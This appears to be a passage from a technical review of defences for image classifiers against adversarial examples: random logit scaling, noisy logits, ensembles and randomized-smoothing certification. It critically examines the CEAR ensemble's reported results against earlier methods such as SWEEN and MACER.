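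Scaling loses most of its protection when the attacker averages over 25 or more queries, although it still does better than the other random defences. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that scaling gives real robustness instead of just delaying the attacker, because raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased the success rate by only about two points. But that attacker did not average, so the results with averaging are better evidence.

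Averaging helps the attacker less when the noise is on the input. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on the attack's progress that improves as the attacker averages more answers. However, averaging never removes one term in the bound, which grows with the noise relative to the step size. For noise on hidden features, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hung-Quang, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that averaging five or ten answers weakened random defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

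An attacker can also get around random scaling without averaging. The factor multiplies every difference between logits equally, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. For the clean 7, the lead of "7" over "1" divided by its lead over "9" is (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.67, whatever the factor. For the altered 7 it is 0.2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.10, and on the boundary with "1" it is zero. Since differences between logits are the logarithms of probability ratios, the attacker can calculate this quotient from a single answer and try to lower it instead of the margin.

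Limited numerical precision would hinder this attack when the factor is large. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a class that trails by 3 logits keeps a usable probability up to a factor of about 29. Every draw from the narrower range would therefore work for the clean 7, but only about 3% of draws from the wider range would. The attacker could repeat a query until a small factor came up. Rounding the published probabilities would hinder the attack more. But in the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the system returns the scaled logits themselves, which would make the calculation easy for any factor. Their adaptive tests average the scores and do not try this attack. Logit noise does not have this weakness, because each class gets its own random number.

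Label-only attacks avoid the problem because scaling never changes the label. Dashtbani and colleagues say so, and add that such attacks often need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. Noise that changes labels can stop a standard label-only attack, but *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts one to random answers by modelling how the label probabilities change near the decision boundary. Against several published random defences, it needed barely larger changes to the input than it did against the same networks undefended. Aithal and Li report zero success rates for label-only attacks on ImageNet, but the attacks they tested lacked this adaptation.

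A defender can also mislead score-based attacks without randomness. AAA, a 2022 defence by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, keeps the label but changes the scores so that the margin often appears to rise when it is falling. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got around this in *Dashed Line Defense* by having the attacker switch between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stopped, which cut accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues independently used nearly the same method and raised the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%.

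Researchers still disagree about whether a defence should be random. Dashtbani and colleagues see AAA's failure as a reason to favour randomness. Fu and colleagues instead propose a fixed rule with many jumps, so that a lower reported margin may mean the attack is either closer to success or further from it. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), including Sadeghzadeh, who co-wrote the earlier paper on random scaling, argue that a determined attacker can average out the randomness. Their defence, which is not random, adjusts the probabilities so that the slope the attacker estimates points away from the true one, while keeping the top class and limiting the total change.

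### Unchanged labels, unchanged transfer

None of this helps against an adversarial example made in advance on another model. Random scaling never changes the label a single network predicts, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or stop transferred examples.

Boundary Defense can change labels only when the network's highest class probability is below a threshold θ. A transferred example that produces logits of 3.6 for "1", 2.4 for "7" and 1.0 for "9" gives "1" a probability of 0.73, which switches off the noise at θ = 0.7. An attacker who crafts examples with a modest confidence margin would often avoid the defence. Aithal and Li left transfer attacks to future work.

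In an ensemble that decides by majority vote, scaling the members' logits changes nothing, because each member casts the same vote as before. If the ensemble averages logits instead, one shared factor also changes nothing. Separate factors act as random weights:

ensemble logits = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ zₖ(x)

Here zₖ(x) is the vector of logits from member k, rₖ is its factor and K is the number of members. Suppose one member gives "7" a margin of 2 over "1" on the handwritten 7, and another gives it a margin of −1. The plain average classifies the image correctly. With separate factors between 0.5 and 10, the ensemble is wrong whenever the second factor is more than twice the first, which happens about 22% of the time. If an attack changes the margins to −2 and 1, the plain average is always wrong, but the ensemble with random factors is right about 22% of the time. The factors make no difference when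 every member prefers the same class, so an attack always succeeds if it makes every member choose the same wrong class.

If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, large factors push each member's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the average is close to a majority vote. In the earlier example, where one fooled member outweighed two correct ones, multiplying each member's logits by several hundred would raise the average probability of "7" from 0.38 to about 0.67, and the ensemble would be right. A fixed factor or an ordinary majority vote would work just as well as a random factor.

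Random scaling also doesn't stop attackers from using queries to train a surrogate and then transferring adversarial examples from it. Papernot and colleagues built their surrogates for the Amazon and Google classifiers using only the returned labels. Random scaling would not have changed those labels, so the surrogates and adversarial examples would have been the same.

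## A certified ensemble with noisy logits

Low transfer between members did not protect ensembles from joint attacks. Randomised smoothing addresses this with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Like noisy logits, it uses random noise, which it adds to the picture. But the proof covers a vote over many noisy copies, so it holds even if the attacker can predict the noise or average it out.

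### How noise can give a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, which may be a single network or an ensemble. They add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to predict on a noisy copy. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

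R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 99% of noisy copies of the handwritten 7 as "7" and the other 1% as "1". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65 = 0.58. No change shorter than 0.58 can make "7" lose the vote.

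The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the attacked picture. The attack shifts the cloud without changing its shape. The two clouds overlap, so a classifier that predicts "7" almost everywhere in the first must also predict it fairly often in the second. To find how often, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst case, the classifier that labels 99% of the first cloud "7" and as little of the second as possible. This classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attack, by an argument from the theory of statistical tests. In the first cloud, it mislabels only the 1% of copies that lie furthest in the attack's direction.

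An attack of length ‖δ‖ moves the cloud towards that boundary, and the share of copies labelled "7" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

| Length of the change | Share still labelled "7" in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.58 | 50% |

This argument holds whatever the attacker knows, so the same limit applies to someone who has all the weights, averages over the noise and attacks every member together. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the limit is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone.

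Noise does not make every classifier more robust, though. If the decision boundary is flat and lies 0.58 from the picture, p_A is 99% with noise of 0.25 and 88% with noise of 0.5, but the certified radius is 0.58 both times, which is the true distance to the boundary. Real networks have more irregular boundaries, and the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) attributes the benefit of smoothing to the removal of jagged regions that bring the boundary close to the picture.

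### The vote and the single answer

The guarantee covers the vote over many noisy copies, but not a system that adds noise once and returns the result. In the worst case above, an attack of length 0.5 leaves the vote correct, but a single noisy answer is wrong 37% of the time, and ten attempts would produce at least one error about 99% of the time.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They use 1 minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B. If the lower bound on p_A is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

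The certified radius depends heavily on the number of copies. With σ = 0.25, 99,000 sevens out of 100,000 copies gives a radius of about 0.57, but 99 out of 100 gives only about 0.34.

Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification, but using too few leads to abstentions. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies, 4% when it used 1,000 and 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

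Sampling also limits the radius that anyone can certify, even for a perfect network. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The largest possible radius is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this is about 3.8σ.

### The radius at Liang and Samavi's noise levels

Liang and Samavi included a robustness guarantee for their fifty-network ensemble, using the members' majority vote as the classifier f. The proof applies to this f because it makes no assumptions about the classifier. However, they define the defended system as the ensemble's answer to one noisy copy of the picture, and the theorem is false for that system because its answer can vary between queries on the same picture. To get the guarantee, the ensemble would have to classify many noisy copies and return the most common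 result.

The certification used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture at 95% confidence, which limits the certified radius to about 3.4σ. The table compares that limit with the average change to a picture that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to fool distilled networks.

| | Noise | Largest radius they could certify | Average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

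On MNIST, the guarantee could in principle cover changes more than three quarters as long as a typical attack. On CIFAR-10, it could cover only about a sixth of that length, even if all 10,000 copies agreed. Using a million copies would raise the CIFAR-10 limit only to about 0.14, so a useful radius requires more noise.

More noise would have been a problem for these networks, because Liang and Samavi had not trained them on noisy pictures. A network that has never seen heavy noise can't be expected to classify noisy pictures correctly, and if it doesn't, p_A is too low to certify anything. Liang and Samavi avoided training on noise because they worried that a network trained to ignore it might keep its old label even after an attacker had changed the picture enough to warrant a new one. Cohen and colleagues do train on noisy pictures, with the same σ that they use for smoothing.

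Liang and Samavi compared their certified radii with the smallest changes that altered the ensemble's answer in their attacks. They report that in some cases a change only slightly larger than the certified radius was enough. They also noticed that raising σ usually increased the radius but made certification more likely to fail.

### How CEAR works

CEAR, the 2026 ensemble from Samavi's group, uses much heavier noise for certification and trains its members to cope with it. The name stands for "Certified Ensemble Adversarial Robustness". Each ensemble has five members, which Sadig and colleagues train and use as follows:

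1. They train a teacher network and record its softened probabilities for clean pictures, at a different temperature for each member, from 2 to 6.
2. They train each member to reproduce those probabilities from noisy versions of the same pictures.
3. When the ensemble is in use, they add fresh noise to the picture, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and combine the members' probabilities.

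The standard deviation of the training noise varies, which should make the members differ. It is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value, so a base of 0.5 gives levels from 0.25 to 0.75. The paper describes one level per member but elsewhere refers to variable noise per input, so it is unclear how often the level changes. If it changed with every input, all five members would train on the same mixture of noise levels, and the variation would do little to make them differ.

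Sadig and colleagues tested two main ways of combining the members. One is a weighted average, with weights proportional to each member's certified accuracy on a separate set of images. The other is the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' probabilities. The geometric median is less sensitive to one extreme member.

In the earlier example of two members at 0.55 for "7" and a fooled third at 0.05, the plain average gave the wrong answer. With only two classes, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 0.55, so the ensemble is right. A weighted average is right only if the fooled member's weight is below 0.1, and weighting by certified accuracies of 25%, 20% and 15% would still give the weakest member a weight of 0.25.

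The paper also describes the median rule in two ways. It defines the rule as a geometric median, but its discussion of computing requirements describes the rule as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a geometric mean. In the example, the geometric mean would give "7" a probability of only about 0.30 after rescaling, so the two rules can give opposite answers. The paper doesn't specify which one produced its results.

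### Where the certified radius comes from

To certify an ensemble, Sadig and colleagues treat all five members and the combining rule together as the classifier f. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their certification does not include the smaller noise that CEAR adds when it is in use.

Including the noise of 0.03 would change almost nothing, because adding it to noise of 0.25 gives a total of about 0.252. On its own, noise of 0.03 could not certify a radius above about 0.11, even with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. CEAR's certified radii therefore come from heavy noise and a vote over many copies, with practically no contribution from the noisy logits.

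An ensemble can still increase the radius by making the vote more decisive. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, raising p_A from 90% to 95% raises the radius from 0.64 to 0.82. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) had already applied this principle in an ensemble called SWEEN, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities and learns the weights from noisy pictures.

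Smoothing the weighted average of the members gives the same result as averaging the smoothed members. Suppose two members have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their probabilities for class "7", averaged over the noise, are 0.9 and 0.7. The ensemble's probability for "7" is then 0.82 either way. SWEEN therefore needs no new theorem, and its members can be trained by any method.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

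Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least that radius. At radius 0 it is close to clean accuracy, except that it counts abstentions as errors. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Sadig and colleagues report for a single smoothed network, SWEEN and two versions of CEAR.

| Noise | Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
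|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Single network | 76% | 37% | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CEAR, fixed training noise, median | 79% | 51% | 31% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CEAR, varied training noise, weighted | 76% | 49% | 36% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Single network | 64% | 38% | 28% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| | SWEEN | 68% | 44% | 34% | 20% | 8% | 0 |
| | CEAR, fixed training noise, median | 70% | 44% | 31% | 25% | 11% | 0 |
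| | CEAR, varied training noise, weighted | 68% | 44% | 36% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 1.0 | Single network | 42% | 23% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| | SWEEN | 43% | 26% | 20% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| | CEAR, fixed training noise, median | 47% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| | CEAR, varied training noise, weighted | 47% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 8% |

As the noise rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy at radius 0 falls from 76% to 64% to 42% for the single network, and from 76% to 68% to 47% for CEAR with varied training noise. Combining five networks recovers about five points at the highest noise level, but the ensemble still misclassifies or abstains on more than half of the unattacked pictures.

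This is a much larger drop in clean accuracy than the earlier noisy-logit ensembles had on CIFAR-10, where noise of 0.03 lowered it by less than three points. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44% at the same three noise levels.

Noise reduces accuracy less on MNIST because a digit stays readable under heavy noise. On this dataset, CEAR with varied training noise reaches 98%, 94% and 91% at radius 0, compared with 97%, 96% and 87% for a single network. At the highest noise level, it certifies 60% of pictures to a radius of 1.0, compared with 42% for the single network.

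The best noise level depends on the radius the defender needs. Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p_A stays the same. If σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and p_A falls from 99% to 90%, the radius grows only from 0.58 to 0.64. If p_A falls to 85% instead, the radius shrinks to 0.52. In the table, noise of 0.25 is best for a radius of 0.5, but it can't certify a radius of 1.0 for any picture.

Varying the training noise has a smaller effect of the same kind. With the weighted average and smoothing noise of 0.25, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0 from 79% to 76% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 31% to 36%. With smoothing noise of 1.0, it left accuracy at radius 0 unchanged at 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 15% to 20%. Sadig and colleagues attribute these gains to greater diversity between the members. Another possible explanation is that training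 on noise well above the base level makes networks steadier far from the original picture, which would help a single network too.

Some of the reported figures cannot be right as they stand. At noise of 0.25, every classifier's certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 1.0, which is four times the noise. The sampling limit grows in proportion to the noise, so certified accuracy should also be zero at a radius of 2.0 when the noise is 0.5. It is for the other classifiers, but CEAR with varied noise has 5%. That result is probably an error unless it used more copies or a lower confidence level. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the single network's reported certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, which is impossible because every picture certified to 0.5 is also certified to 0.4.

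### Other published results

CEAR's advantage also depends on the baselines. Liu, Feng and colleagues tested SWEEN on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 networks, which CEAR also uses, and got considerably higher results than Sadig and colleagues report for SWEEN. The next table compares the two sets of results at noise of 1.0.

| Classifier | Source of the figures | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
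| Single network | Sadig and colleagues | 42% | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | Sadig and colleagues | 43% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted | Sadig and colleagues | 47% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| Single network | Liu, Feng and colleagues | 51.4% | 37.9% | 24.6% | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| SWEEN, eight networks | Liu, Feng and colleagues | 54.1% | 41.0% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Single network, MACER training | Liu, Feng and colleagues | 45% | 38% | 32% | 25% | 18% |

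An ordinary smoothed ResNet-110 from 2020 does better than CEAR up to a radius of 1.0 and only slightly worse at 1.5 and 2.0. At the two lower noise levels, it roughly matches CEAR. The last row comes from a single network trained with MACER, a method designed to enlarge the certified radius directly. It certifies 18% of pictures to a radius of 2.0, more than twice CEAR's share, and is only two points below CEAR at radius 0.

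The two papers may have used different amounts of training data or different certification settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison. For example, Sadig and colleagues mention a distinct training set for each member, and smaller sets could have lowered all their results. CEAR improves on the baselines they trained themselves, but the published figures don't support their claim that it certifies more at large radii than the best existing methods, because SWEEN and MACER had both reported higher figures six years earlier.

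They also give no realistic estimate of how long certified answers would take. They report that the weighted ensemble processes 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in 162 seconds, about 0.016 seconds each. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with a single network of the same depth, so the 162 seconds cannot include certification and probably cover one noisy pass per picture. At that rate, a vote over 100 noisy copies would take about 1.6 seconds per picture.

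Liu, Feng and colleagues reduced the computation needed for certification by stopping early when the first few members agree. At noise of 0.25, this cut the number of network evaluations for an ensemble of six from 600,600 to about 247,000 per picture, and the average certified radius fell only from 0.560 to 0.547.

### The transfer test

Sadig and colleagues tested transfer separately from certification. They used three attacks from Auto-Attack to craft adversarial examples on one member at a time, then measured how often these succeeded across the ensemble. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 and MNIST for attacks limited by either the Euclidean length of the change or the change to each pixel.

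| Classifier | CIFAR-10, length 0.35 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 per pixel | MNIST, length 1.0 | MNIST, 0.2 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 33.2% | 96.6% | 12.2% | 99.8% |
| SWEEN | 45.3% | 60.1% | 11.2% | 56.3% |
| CEAR, fixed training noise, median | 19.9% | 48.3% | 9.1% | 50.1% |
| CEAR, varied training noise, weighted | 16.8% | 46.0% | 10.6% | 44.6% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks on one ensemble member at a time had a 46.0% success rate against CEAR and 60.1% against SWEEN, so CEAR seems to resist this kind of attack better than the paper's version of SWEEN. CEAR's clean accuracy in this test was also slightly higher, at 81.0% compared with 80.2%.

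The single network's 96.6% is not a fair baseline for transfer, because the attacker crafted each example on the same network that had to classify it. An attack on one member of five directly controls only one of the five outputs, so some improvement would be likely even if the defence added nothing. Five ordinary networks attacked in the same way would be a better control.

It is also unclear whether a success means fooling the combined answer or fooling a member. If the rate is an average over all five members, it includes the one the attacker targeted. If that member is always fooled, a rate of 46.0% would mean that about a third of the examples transfer to each of the other members, and SWEEN's 60.1% would mean about half.

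The results for changes of limited length are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time against SWEEN but only 33.2% against the single network. An ensemble attacked through one member should normally do better than a network attacked directly. This suggests that something other than the number of networks differed between the two tests, which also makes SWEEN a less reliable baseline for CEAR.

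The test also gives little evidence about the effect of the noise on the input. Sadig and colleagues removed only the varied training noise, and both versions of CEAR kept the noise at inference. Removing the varied training noise raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 46.0% to 48.3%, but the combining rule also changed, from a weighted average to the median. The version with fixed training noise kept most of CEAR's advantage over SWEEN. That advantage could come from its distillation, its inference noise or its combining rule, all of which differ from SWEEN's.

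Sadig and colleagues say their attacker has full access to every member's weights and gradients. Such an attacker would attack all the members jointly, a method that had defeated earlier ensembles with low measured transfer. The attacker could also use expectation over transformation (EOT) or leave the noise out. Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions EOT. Sadig and colleagues also left out the gradient-free Square attack, the fourth part of Auto-Attack. This omission matters for CEAR because the stated purpose of its inference noise is to obfuscate the gradients.

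The CEAR paper cites the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients as the reason for adding a certificate, but the certificate covers very little of the per-pixel test. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.03 produces a total change with a Euclidean length of about 1.66. Smoothing with noise of 0.25 cannot certify robustness to a change that large. Even with noise of 1.0, CEAR certifies only 15% of pictures to a radius of 1.5 and 10% to 1.75. For most of the pictures that withstood the per-pixel attacks, the only evidence of robustness is that these particular attacks failed.
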